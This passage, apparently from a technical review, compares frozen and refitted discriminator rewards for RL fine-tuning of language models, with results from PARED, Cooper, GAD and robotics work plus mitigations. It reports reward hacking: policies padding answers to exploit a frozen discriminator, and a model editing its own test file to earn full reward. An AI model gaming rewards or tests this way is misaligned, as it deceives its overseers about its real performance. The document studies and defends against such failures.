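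Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak true score. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller one, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring, since one might expect a more capable policy to exploit the reward sooner, but both policies were small by current standards.

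These rewards came from preference labels, so the fitted numbers don't transfer to discriminators, but the shape of the curve seems fairly general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits the win rates of methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### PARED with and without length

Wiliński and colleagues ran the most informative test of a frozen discriminator. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 1,250 steps against frozen and refitted versions of PARED, their discriminator, which uses eight numerical features of each response. They started from either the original model or the fine-tuned one, and ran each combination with all eight features and again without length. The table gives each policy's win rate against the original model, excluding ties. SFT alone reached 79.0%.

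| Features | Starting policy | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| With length | Original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| With length | After SFT | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | Original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Without length | After SFT | 83.7% | 84.6% |

When length was one of the features, training the fine-tuned model on the frozen reward undid most of the gains from SFT. The policy's answers averaged 574 tokens over the first 50 steps and 1,480 over the last 50, compared with 532 for the demonstrations. In the refitted run, the mean rose from 553 to 648. The frozen discriminator's AUC on held-out prompts fell to 0.076, so the policy's answers outscored the demonstrations about 92% of the time. When the judge compared the two trained policies, it preferred the refitted one in 84.2% of the pairs it could decide.

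The discriminators' weights explain why longer answers scored well. If an answer rated 8 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens and its ratings stay the same, the adult discriminator's logit rises by about 2.8 and the child discriminator's by about 2.2, ignoring the topic terms. Those increases would raise a 50% chance of being the expert's answer to 94% and 90% respectively. The cap on $\log D$ gave little protection because GRPO rescales whatever differences remain.

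The weights favoured length even though the expert's answers weren't longer on average than the fine-tuned model's. The eight features barely separated the two sources after SFT, so the weights may largely reflect chance. A few very long demonstrations may also have influenced the weights, since only the policy's answers had a token limit.

The frozen reward did far less damage when training started from the original model. The next table gives the last logged diagnostics for the runs that included length. The length gap is the average number of tokens by which the policy's answer lengths would need to shift to match the expert's length distribution.

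| Starting policy | Discriminator | AUC (adult, child) | Length gap in tokens (adult, child) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | Frozen | 0.094, 0.057 | 948, 987 |
| After SFT | Refitted | 0.546, 0.533 | 174, 133 |
| Original model | Frozen | 0.567, 0.657 | 92, 53 |
| Original model | Refitted | 0.647, 0.722 | 102, 39 |

When training started from the original model, the policies trained against frozen and refitted rewards matched the expert's answer lengths about equally well. In a direct comparison, the policy trained against the refitted reward won 53.4% of decided pairs, with an interval that includes 50%. A likely reason for the similar results is that the original model's answers were worse than GPT-5.1's, so the policy could gain reward by improving its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. After SFT, most of that gap was gone, and length was an easier way to raise the score.

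The runs without length show that a frozen reward can work. Starting from SFT, the frozen reward raised the win rate from 79.0% to 83.7%, within a point of the refitted version. The rate rose for both audiences, from 71.9% to 79.0% for adults and from 85.8% to 88.4% for children. Starting from the original model, without SFT, the frozen reward reached 83.2%. The judge evaluated the runs without length in a separate batch, so comparing them with SFT is less exact than comparing the frozen and refitted rewards. The intervals for SFT alone and for the frozen reward after SFT also overlap slightly.

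So the same algorithm with the same $\beta$ and number of steps produced both a severe failure and a useful improvement, depending on whether length was one of the discriminator's inputs. Developers can remove an exploitable feature only if they identify it, and that was easy here because the discriminator had only a few named inputs. Removing the feature also won't always be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that correcting for length in the training objective didn't prevent over-optimisation and might have made it worse. In those experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

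All the frozen runs used one small model, demonstrations from GPT-5.1 and a single language-model judge. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's bias towards certain styles or lengths may explain part of the gains. Their intervals account for the limited number of test comparisons but not for randomness in the judge or in training, so a second run without length might do noticeably better or worse. A longer run might also find a way to exploit the two ratings.

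### A discriminator that reads the whole answer

The failure looked similar in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, where the frozen discriminator was a full language model that read the complete text. After about 300 steps, the policy's answers had grown to as many as 1,300 tokens, close to the 1,536-token limit. Training remained stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning.

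The two runs also differed in how the researchers prepared the discriminator. They trained the frozen one on negative samples from only one fine-tuned model. The result is therefore good evidence against freezing a discriminator trained on such a narrow set, but it doesn't show that one trained on a broader set would also fail.

The 300-step mark is not a general limit either. At 256 prompts per step, the policy had trained on about 77,000 prompts by then, whereas a complete PARED run covered about 20,000. The learning rate and KL penalty strength also affect how far each step moves the policy.

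### A static reward for correct answers

A reward model can fail even when it is trained to judge correctness and given the right answer for comparison. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to judge solutions to mathematics problems, using 58,700 solutions from 11 language models. The classifier read the problem, a reference answer and the policy's solution, then estimated the probability that the solution was correct. It was right 89.4% of the time on a separate benchmark.

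Hong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with this classifier as a fixed reward. Around step 120, the policy's accuracy on 500 test problems dropped from 58% to below 52%, while its average training reward rose to nearly 1.0. The final policy solved 29.7% of these problems, down from 54.6% before training. On a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 30.8%. A second model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, also got worse. When the researchers kept updating the classifier during training, accuracy on the 500 problems reached 58.1%.

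This reward learned from correctness labels rather than from the difference between an expert and a policy, so it wasn't a discriminator in the sense used here. That arguably makes the result more worrying, because the reward collapsed even though it had correctness labels and was given a reference answer, and a plain discriminator has neither. On the other hand, the KL coefficient was only 0.001, a tenth of the value used for PARED, so the policy had more freedom to exploit the classifier.

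Other fixed rewards have remained useful throughout long runs. Dou and colleagues' POLAR, which also compares each answer with a reference, stayed fixed for about 1,200 batches and improved all four of the models they trained. Its training on 184 policies and on human rankings may explain the better result, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

### Earlier evidence from robotics and simulated control

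Roboticists met this problem before language-model researchers did. It is often easier to show a robot what success looks like than to write a reward, so developers train a classifier on images of success and reward the robot for images that the classifier accepts. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) explains that the robot can reach states that are unlike any in the training data and that the classifier wrongly labels as successes. The paper argues that a fixed classifier can avoid this only if its negative examples cover the entire state space.

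They compared four versions of the reward on a real robot arm, with 80 images of success for each task. One version was fixed, one kept learning to reject images from the robot's own attempts, one kept learning from a person's labels, and one combined both kinds of learning. The table shows how often the trained robot succeeded in ten trials.

| Task | Fixed | Robot's own images | Human labels | Both |
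|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The person labelled only 25 to 75 images per run. Singh and colleagues requested labels for the images that the classifier had scored highest since the previous request, because an image that fools the classifier must have a high score. The same reasoning supports regularly reading a language model's highest-scoring answers during training.

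Some failures with a fixed reward may occur because the reward is hard to optimise, rather than because the policy exploits its errors. In a simulated door-opening task, the fixed classifier failed in all but one run, but so did a true reward that the robot received only on success. A classifier whose output changes abruptly from failure to success gives a robot little guidance, even when it is accurate.

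A reward can also fail when developers use it to train a second policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from preferences while training a policy on them. They then froze each reward and trained a new, randomly initialised policy on it. On a simulated running robot, training the original policy more between rounds of data collection improved that policy but made the new ones worse.

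McKinney and colleagues suggest that the heavily trained policy produced mostly good behaviour, so the reward model was trained on few examples of the poor and middling behaviour that a new policy starts with. In a small task with two rooms, the original policy mostly stayed in the rewarded room, so the reward model had little data from the other room. It sometimes gave very high scores to places there, which attracted new policies.

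A discriminator fitted on the starting policy has its gap at the end of the run instead of the beginning. McKinney and colleagues used preference labels, so their results are only indirect evidence about discriminators, but the adversarial rewards that Gleave and colleagues tested failed on new policies in a similar way. Anyone who publishes a frozen reward for others to use should therefore test it on new policies, even if it trained the first one well.

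Two more recent studies had better results from frozen rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to correct flawed rewards, then trained new policies on the corrected versions. These policies were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose control and pandemic policy. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward. They recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as they used during correction.

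*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested a reward model frozen after an initial phase of data collection. Freezing was enough in tasks where the early data already captured the true reward. In one continuous-control run, though, the predicted total reward rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed. Because this happened with only one random seed, it barely changed the average. Averages can therefore hide occasional severe failures of a frozen reward, so developers should examine each run separately.

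### Warning signs to log

AUC takes little compute to track because, with a frozen discriminator, developers need to score the held-out demonstrations only once. They can then compare those scores with the scores of fresh policy answers every 50 steps or so. An AUC below 0.5 means the policy's answers usually outscore the expert's, so the policy has gone past the expert on whatever the discriminator measures.

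AUC can fall even when the policy's answers improve. Suppose the expert gives the better of two types of answer 80% of the time, and training raises the policy's share from 20% to 98.5%. AUC then falls to about 0.41, although the policy now gives the better answer more often than the expert. An AUC of 0.076 is much harder to explain this way, especially when the policy's answers are nearly three times as long as the expert's.

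An AUC near 0.5 doesn't prove success either. In the refitted PARED run after SFT, the AUC stayed close to 0.54, but a statistical measure of the distance between the policy's and the expert's features rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236. The judge's win rate improved anyway, so matching the expert's scores, matching its features and writing good answers are separate achievements.

Developers should also compare average scores, because a few answers with extreme scores can raise the policy's average above the expert's while AUC stays above 0.5. In image generation, *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats an average score above that of the reference images as a sign of potential exploitation. The rewards in that case were existing preference models, which gave many high-quality reference images low scores from the beginning. A discriminator learns to score demonstrations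 above the policy's samples, so a policy average above the expert's should be a stronger sign of exploitation when the reward is a discriminator.

Good training and exploitation can't be told apart by the reward's value alone. Mao and colleagues trained one image generator on a fixed reward and another on a reward they updated during training. The fixed reward model scored them almost identically, at 22.82 and 22.78, but people preferred the second generator's image quality in 70% of comparisons. An impossibly high score is clearer evidence of exploitation. In *Cooper*, the average reward was near 1.0, meaning that the classifier judged almost every solution correct, while the policy was solving about half of the test problems.

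Answer length should be plotted separately because it drifted in both direct tests of a frozen discriminator. The plot should show the whole distribution and the share of answers that reach the token limit, since the mean can hide a small group of very long answers. Steady growth beyond the length of the demonstrations is more suspicious than growth towards it. Some growth is harmless, as in the refitted PARED run, where answers became about 100 tokens longer and the win rate rose.

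A policy can exploit tone, layout or flattery while its response length stays stable. Length is worth plotting even when the discriminator is refitted during training. In *Right in the Right Way*, the discriminator that read whole stories made the policy's story lengths swing back and forth, although the researchers kept refitting it. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* also kept updating its discriminator, but chose its best checkpoint only from those with an acceptable response length.

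Falling diversity can reveal a problem that a judge can't detect by reading one answer at a time. In another experiment, *Right in the Right Way* rewarded a model for stories that a fixed language-model judge preferred to human ones. More than half of the resulting stories were ominous, compared with 10% of the human ones, and about 30% were overwritten. A stronger judge with a different prompt still rated them well above the starting model's stories.

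Developers should compare the policy's diversity with that of the demonstrations, because less variety is sometimes correct. If the GPT-5.1 demonstrations answer nearly every dangerous request from a child with a refusal and advice to talk to an adult, a good policy should become equally repetitive on those requests. Developers can label a few hundred of the policy's answers by tone, structure and opening, then check whether any category is far more common than in the demonstrations.

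The most direct evidence of exploitation is a trusted judge's score that falls while the reward rises. The judge can be a program. *Right in the Right Way* trained a small model on number puzzles, and for each one the model returned a solution and the file of tests used to check it. The training reward used the returned tests, so the model could earn full reward by editing them. Running each solution against the original tests exposed the cheating. With the training reward alone, the cheating rate stayed above 96% at all three KL coefficients tested, including 0.01. The researchers explain that a cheating answer can reuse much of the usual text, so a small KL divergence isn't good evidence that the policy is behaving as intended.

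If no exact check exists, a second score can still help reveal the failure. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and logged one reward for their similarity to human critiques and another for the final verdict. Late in training, the similarity reward rose while the verdict reward fell, and the outputs became extremely long as the model learned to repeat the same critique.

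A language-model judge may share the reward's bias towards long or confident answers, in which case both scores rise together and the plot shows no problem. Having people occasionally read some of the answers, especially those with high rewards, is a partial safeguard. Also, with only a few hundred comparisons, a fall of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

Choosing checkpoints by the judge's win rate introduces another bias. If developers evaluate 25 checkpoints and keep the one that scores highest, part of its win rate is luck. In a side experiment, Wiliński and colleagues selected two checkpoints using the same prompts as for the reported results, and they warn that those win rates may be optimistic. Developers can avoid this by choosing checkpoints on one set of prompts and keeping another for the final evaluation.

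## Making a frozen reward safer to optimise

Developers can make exploitation less likely without refitting the discriminator by limiting how far the policy moves, giving it a target below the highest possible score, or lowering the score of unfamiliar responses. Few experiments have tested these measures on frozen discriminators, so much of the evidence comes from preference models, other classifiers and robots.

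### What a KL penalty can and can't prevent

The KL penalty can make a large difference to how natural the text is. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to complete film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Another language model rated only 9% of completions as human-like after training without a penalty, but 74% at $\beta = 0.1$. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* (2022) had found a similar trade-off with the much smaller GPT-2, which easily reached a high reward without the penalty but wrote less fluent text.

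However, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$. If a policy scores above $t$ on a fraction $1/t$ of its responses, its average score rises by about 1 or more, however large $t$ is. The table shows the KL divergence this requires if the reference policy's chance of exceeding $t$ is $t^{-3}$ (a heavy tail) or $e^{-t}$ (a light one).

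| Score exceeded | Share of responses | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When the reward has a heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain in reward with almost no penalty by writing rarer and more extreme responses. If those high scores are errors, true quality may not improve at all.

This can't happen when the reward is $\log D$, which never exceeds 0, or when it is an exact log-density ratio. If the negative samples come from the reference policy, the ratio $p_E/q$ averages 1 over that policy's responses, so at most a fraction $e^{-t}$ of them can have a logit above $t$. A heavy tail would have to come from the discriminator's errors, and the logit has no upper bound to limit them.

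Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public preference models and found little sign of them. One model's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, although its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

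Light-tailed errors are not enough on their own. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty keeps raising true quality if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. In their example where independence fails, true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score has an error with a standard deviation of 2 for responses within 1 of the average, and is exact for all others. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but a response that scores 5 is still several thousand times more likely to be an ordinary one with a large positive error than an excellent one.

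They think quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because error and quality were not independent. A discriminator that overrates length has the same problem, because padding raises the score while making the answer worse. A KL penalty can slow the policy's move towards padded answers, but it penalises an equally large move towards better answers by the same amount.

### Stopping early or selecting without training

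Early stopping limits the same movement by using a trusted judge to decide when to end training. Gao and colleagues' fitted curve, which comes from preference-style rewards, suggests that stopping too early does less harm than training too long, so it is better to stop when the judge's results are unclear. Wiliński and colleagues compared final policies in their frozen-reward runs, so it is unclear whether the failed run had produced a policy better than SFT alone earlier in training.

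The judge used to decide when to stop optimising has to measure something other than the learned reward. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* plotted accuracy on held-out questions next to the reward and the discriminator's accuracy, but only as a diagnostic. A stopping rule could use the same held-out accuracy curve. The rule would still fail if the judge shared the reward's biases, and if the reward is wrong from the start, the rule can at best return the starting policy.

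Best-of-N avoids training the policy. It can make any response at most N times as likely, so at N = 16 the one-in-a-million junk response from the earlier example would appear at most once in 62,500 answers. The KL divergence from the original policy is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or 1.8 nats at N = 16. Each answer then requires 16 times as much generation.

The evidence here does come from discriminators trained on demonstrations, but it is mixed. Selection helped a little with PARED but made the answers worse with two of Sun and van der Schaar's discriminators, so limiting optimisation doesn't help when the reward ranks the policy's answers wrongly. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) notes that Sun and van der Schaar didn't test tasks that need a lot of reasoning.

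### Aiming for the demonstrations' score

Rita and colleagues' method, Reward Calibration from Demonstration (RCfD), changes what the policy gets credit for. If $y_d$ is the demonstration for prompt $x$, the new reward is

$$R_{\text{RCfD}}(x,y) = -\left(r(x,y) - r(x,y_d)\right)^2.$$

The best response now scores the same as the demonstration, and scoring above it is as bad as scoring below it by the same amount. The method needs a demonstration for every training prompt. The film-review experiment used no KL penalty.

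| Policy | Sentiment score | Judged positive | Judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2.01 | 94% | 73% |
| Before training | 1.10 | 73% | 68% |
| SFT | 1.58 | 77% | 60% |
| Highest score, β = 0 | 2.96 | 94% | 9% |
| Highest score, β = 0.1 | 2.52 | 94% | 74% |
| Highest score, β = 0.3 | 2.01 | 89% | 66% |
| RCfD | 1.97 | 93% | 68% |

RCfD prevented the collapse, but a well-chosen KL penalty did slightly better on both judged measures. RCfD's main advantage is that developers don't have to search for the penalty's weight, $\beta$.

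Another experiment rewarded the model for writing text to which a frozen copy of it assigned high probability. Ordinary training produced endless repetition, and the judge classified only 1% of the texts as human. With RCfD, the share was 33%, up from 20% before training, but adjusting the sampling settings without any training also achieved 33%.

The summarisation experiment is more relevant to discriminators because it shows what happens when a score omits something important. Rita and colleagues used a preference model as the reward. The RCfD policy's summaries scored 4.17, close to the demonstrations' 4.14, but averaged 138 tokens, compared with 40 for the demonstrations. Adding a second calibrated reward for length reduced the average to 39 tokens, but as with PARED, someone had to notice the problem before it could be fixed.

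Whether RCfD helps with a wrong score therefore depends on the size of the error. If the junk response scores 8 and the demonstration scores 1.4, the squared distance gives the junk response a reward of about −44. RCfD also prevents overshoot when the score is a correct but outdated ratio. In the earlier length example, a 600-token demonstration scores 0.5 under the frozen ratio, so a 600-token answer gets the highest reward and a 1,500-token answer gets a very low one. But a padded, unhelpful answer also gets the highest reward if it scores the same as the demonstration.

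None of these experiments used a discriminator trained on demonstrations. RCfD would probably have kept the frozen PARED policy from writing 1,480-token answers, since those answers usually outscored the demonstrations. It would do nothing while every response in a group scores below the demonstration, because the squared distance then ranks the responses exactly as the original score does.

For discriminators, it seems sensible to use the logit to calculate the distance, because $\log D$ squeezes all high scores together near 0. It also seems sensible to score each demonstration with a discriminator that didn't train on it, because a discriminator that has memorised its demonstrations gives them inflated scores, which would set the target too high.

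### Bounds, ensembles and smoothness

A bounded reward limits the effect of any single scoring mistake. If rewards span an interval of width $B$, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response at most $e^{B/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. With $D$ as the reward, $B$ is 1, so the limit is about 148 at $\beta = 0.2$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. This guarantee doesn't apply to standard GRPO, because it rescales every group's rewards.

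In *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020) compared the bounded reward $D$ with the unbounded $-\log(1-D)$ on six simulated robots. The bounded reward raised the score from 1,013 to 3,413 on a four-legged robot and from 8,781 to 10,133 on a humanoid, and made little difference on the other four. Their discriminator kept learning, so the reward was not frozen, and they reported the best of five runs for each method.

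An ensemble of reward models gives a lower score where its members disagree. Developers train the models separately and use the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation. This removes mistakes that only one model makes, but discriminators trained on the same demonstrations will probably share many mistakes, which the ensemble can't remove.

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) tested using the lowest score from several reward models as the reward. The models had different random starting weights and learned from states labelled with rewards. On a simulated walking task, the ensemble beat a single model at first, but the policy soon deteriorated because it reached states where none of the models was reliable. Varying the negative samples or the input features, as well as the starting weights, might produce more useful disagreement between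 the models.

A smoothness penalty limits how sharply the score can change between similar inputs. It should reduce errors caused by one unusual word, but not a steady bias towards length, because a score that rises by 1 for every 100 tokens is already smooth. Other forms of regularisation can help the discriminator learn the right features. In one of Xu and Denil's robot tasks, a refitted discriminator overfitted from the start unless they randomly altered its training images.

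### Allowing for good negative samples

An ordinary discriminator learns to score every policy sample below the demonstrations, even samples that are just as good. Positive-unlabelled learning treats the policy's samples as an unlabelled mixture instead. Let $\eta$ be the share of those samples that are as good as demonstrations. Xu and Denil minimise, apart from a small tolerance,

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[-\log D] + \max\left(0,\; \mathbb{E}_{q}[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[-\log(1-D)]\right).$$

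The subtraction removes the good samples' expected contribution and leaves an estimate of the loss on the bad ones. The true loss can't be negative, so the maximum stops the discriminator from lowering its training loss by pushing the estimate below zero.

With unlimited data and a suitable $\eta$, the best output is $D = \eta\,p_E/q$, which ranks responses in the same order as an ordinary discriminator. The method helps when data is limited, because the discriminator can give high scores to a share $\eta$ of the policy's samples without penalty, so training pushes it less to find accidental differences between those samples and the demonstrations.

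Xu and Denil tested this on simulated robots with a discriminator that kept learning. In a task where an arm lifts an object, the policy performed nearly as well as the expert and better than the ordinary method. The new discriminator continued to classify held-out demonstrations as successes, while the ordinary one gradually stopped doing so. The best $\eta$ was 0.5. Lower values made the discriminator classify too much as failure, and higher values too much as success.

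Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, provide evidence for a frozen reward. They trained a discriminator on a fixed collection of robot episodes, used it to label the whole collection with rewards, and trained a policy on the labelled episodes. The table gives the average return on two tasks with a simulated arm.

| Training method | Slide | Stack banana |
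|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Cloning all episodes | 103 | 210 |
| Frozen reward, ordinary loss | 173 | 232 |
| Frozen reward, positive-unlabelled loss | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

When Żołna and colleagues gave every demonstration state a reward of 1 and every other state 0, the returns were only 58 and 208. They compare this reward to a completely overfitted discriminator.

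The policy's training method probably matters as much as the loss. The policy only imitated actions already in the dataset, favouring those with a higher estimated value than its own actions, so it had little chance to find new ways to exploit the reward. A similar approach for text would be to generate a fixed pool of answers, score them once, and fine-tune on the best. This would be safer than GRPO, but the policy would learn less from answers that the original model rarely writes.

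Choosing $\eta$ is easier for a frozen reward because its negative set doesn't change, so a constant value is appropriate. A judge could estimate that value by counting how often a policy answer is at least as good as the expert's. Xu and Denil also kept $\eta$ constant, although in their experiments the right value rose as the policy improved. Deliberately damaged demonstrations are known to be bad, so they should keep their ordinary negative label.

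### Rewards that need no negative samples

The discriminator's score grows without limit as a response becomes less typical of $q$. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, avoid this by estimating only where the expert data lie. They take a neural network $f$ with fixed random weights and train a second network $\hat f$ to reproduce its outputs on expert data. The second network's error is usually small near those data and larger elsewhere. The reward is

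$$r(s,a) = \exp\left(-\sigma\,\|\hat f(s,a) - f(s,a)\|^2\right),$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ is the action and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward falls. It stays fixed and never exceeds 1, so exaggerating an expert's habit earns nothing extra.

This reward roughly matched or beat Ho and Ermon's adversarial method on three of five simulated robot tasks, but did somewhat worse on the fourth and much worse on the fifth. Its results usually varied less between evaluation runs. In a driving simulator with one human demonstration, the car trained with this reward travelled an average of 4,825 units out of a possible 7,485 before a collision, compared with 795 for the adversarial method. The driving reward included an extra penalty for ending far from the expert data.

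When the policy starts far from the expert, the reward is close to 0 everywhere and gives little guidance. On two of the robot tasks, the policy needed behavioural cloning first. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) also warns about this problem. The method can also do poorly when data are sparse. When Wang and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of the demonstrations in their 2020 experiments, it scored 1,057 on a hopping robot, against 3,827 for the adversarial method.

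An expert that behaves randomly may also make the reward flat, since its data may eventually cover every possible action. This seriously limits the reward for language, where many answers are possible and a typical answer isn't always a good one. The reward probably works better as a check on a discriminator than as a replacement for one. Wang and colleagues multiplied the reward by a refitted discriminator's output and scored 4,176 on the four-legged robot, compared with 3,413 for the bounded discriminator alone.

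One factor in the same product could be a frozen discriminator's output, $D$. A 1,500-token answer might get a high $D$, but if no demonstration was nearly that long, the other factor would be close to 0. With PARED's eight numbers, a simple measure of distance from the demonstrations would serve the same purpose. Either version would also penalise a good answer of a kind the expert never wrote.

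### Adding an independent check

If a program can test part of the answer, developers can give the discriminator's reward only to responses that pass. Adding a correctness bonus to the discriminator's reward is less reliable. In the earlier example with one-line summaries, a wrong answer with a summary outscored a correct answer without one by 4.4, so the bonus would have to exceed 4.4 to reverse that ranking. A strict condition always reverses it, but gives no signal when every response in a group fails.

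A check can also have loopholes. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues note that checking only the final answer can reward lucky guesses and invented reasoning, and that coding agents may rewrite their tests. The discriminator might catch some of this, because expert solutions rarely contain such tricks. *Right in the Right Way* combines a check with a discriminator partly for this purpose, but its discriminator keeps learning. If the goal is an answer that suits a child, for example, developers can only check simpler requirements, such as completeness and a length limit.

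### Settings for one training run

Suppose developers have 4,000 GPT-5.1 answers, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B model, and a frozen PARED discriminator that excludes length. The settings below are a cautious starting point, but nobody has tested them together.

| Choice | Setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting and reference policy | The fine-tuned model | Frozen discriminator (PARED) |
| Reward | One $\log D$ score per response | Frozen discriminator (PARED) |
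| KL penalty | $\beta = 0.1$ | Carried over from a sentiment classifier |
| Maximum length of training | 1,250 steps | Frozen discriminator (PARED) |
| Stopping rule | Judge every 100 steps and stop after two failures in a row to beat the best checkpoint | Carried over from preference-based rewards |
| AUC alarm | Stop below 0.25 | Sign from PARED, threshold a judgement |
| Length alarm | Pause above 665 tokens on average | Sign from PARED, threshold a judgement |

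The value of $\beta$ is the least certain choice. PARED used 0.01, and the run without length succeeded at that value, so 0.1 may slow training too much. If the judge's scores have not improved after 300 steps, developers can restart at 0.03. They should choose the new value using the judge's results rather than the learned reward, because lowering $\beta$ will nearly always raise the learned reward.

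The stopping rule uses a judge from a different model family to compare each checkpoint with the best one so far on 400 validation prompts, with each pair of responses shown in both orders. A checkpoint with a true win rate of 53% among decided comparisons would still score 50% or lower about one time in nine by chance, so a single failure to beat the best checkpoint is weak evidence that progress has ended. Developers keep the best checkpoint and test it once on prompts they haven't used before.

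The alarms can stop the run sooner. In the earlier length example, AUC was 0.24 when the policy had overshot the expert by as much as it had originally fallen short. The length alarm is set at 665 tokens, which is 25% above the demonstrations' average of 532 and just above the successful refitted run's 648. When it goes off, developers should read the 50 highest-scoring answers before deciding whether to continue. If the stopping rule returns the fine-tuned model itself even at the lower $\beta$, the frozen reward probably can't improve this policy further, and the discriminator needs new negative samples.

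## Refitting the reward as the policy changes

Developers who refit the discriminator have to decide how often to do it. Let $k$ be the number of policy updates between refits. If $k$ covers the whole run, the reward is frozen. If $k$ is a few hundred, developers refit in rounds, and if $k$ is 1, the reward changes at every step. The loop is the same in each case:

1. Fit the discriminator on the demonstrations and on samples from the starting policy.
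2. Train the policy against it for $k$ updates.
3. Sample the current policy on the demonstrations' prompts.
4. Update the discriminator on the demonstrations and a mixture of new and older samples.
5. Go back to step 2 until a trusted judge finds no further improvement.

Refitting reuses the same expert demonstrations. At $k=1$ it also needs few extra samples, because the policy has just generated answers for its own update. Most of the extra compute goes to training the discriminator, and the amount depends on the discriminator's size. Developers who refit in rounds can repeat the fidelity tests after each refit, which isn't practical when the reward changes at every step.

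Refitting the reward once is close to keeping it frozen. The recipe for negative samples given earlier already includes one refit, between the trial discriminator and the final version.

### Updating at every step

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* provides the main example of continuous updating, a method called Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). The expert, or teacher, was GPT-5-Chat, and the students were five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output that scores a whole response. The two models train against each other, the discriminator to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss and the student to raise its average score using GRPO with eight responses per prompt.

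Training ran for three passes through the data, about 2,400 steps. The first was a joint warm-up, in which the student learned from the teacher's answers by SFT while the discriminator learned to separate the teacher's answers from the student's. The game ran for the other two passes. GPT-4o then scored the answers to 500 held-out prompts. The teacher's answers scored 51.7 and averaged 329 tokens.

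| Student | Before training | SFT | GAD | Tokens, SFT | Tokens, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GAD beat SFT for every student, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. It also did better on three other sets of prompts. On one of them, SFT made all three Qwen students worse, while GAD improved them.

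Some of GAD's gain may come from length, because language-model judges often favour longer answers. The GAD students' answers were 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's, while the SFT students matched the teacher's length closely. A discriminator that kept up with the policy should have penalised the extra length. Human annotators also preferred GAD in more than half of the pairs in almost every comparison, which is somewhat reassuring, but people can favour longer answers too.

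Warming up the discriminator mattered more than warming up the student. Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.0 without the discriminator warm-up, slightly below SFT alone, and 49.7 when only the student skipped its warm-up. An untrained discriminator apparently can't give useful feedback to a student that has already learned to imitate the teacher.

Using a larger, 7-billion-parameter discriminator with the 3-billion-parameter student lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. By contrast, Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models led to better policies when the rewards were frozen. This is probably because a frozen reward model can't improve during training, while a strong discriminator that keeps learning can soon tell expert data from policy samples too easily to guide the policy.

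### A critic that reasons before judging

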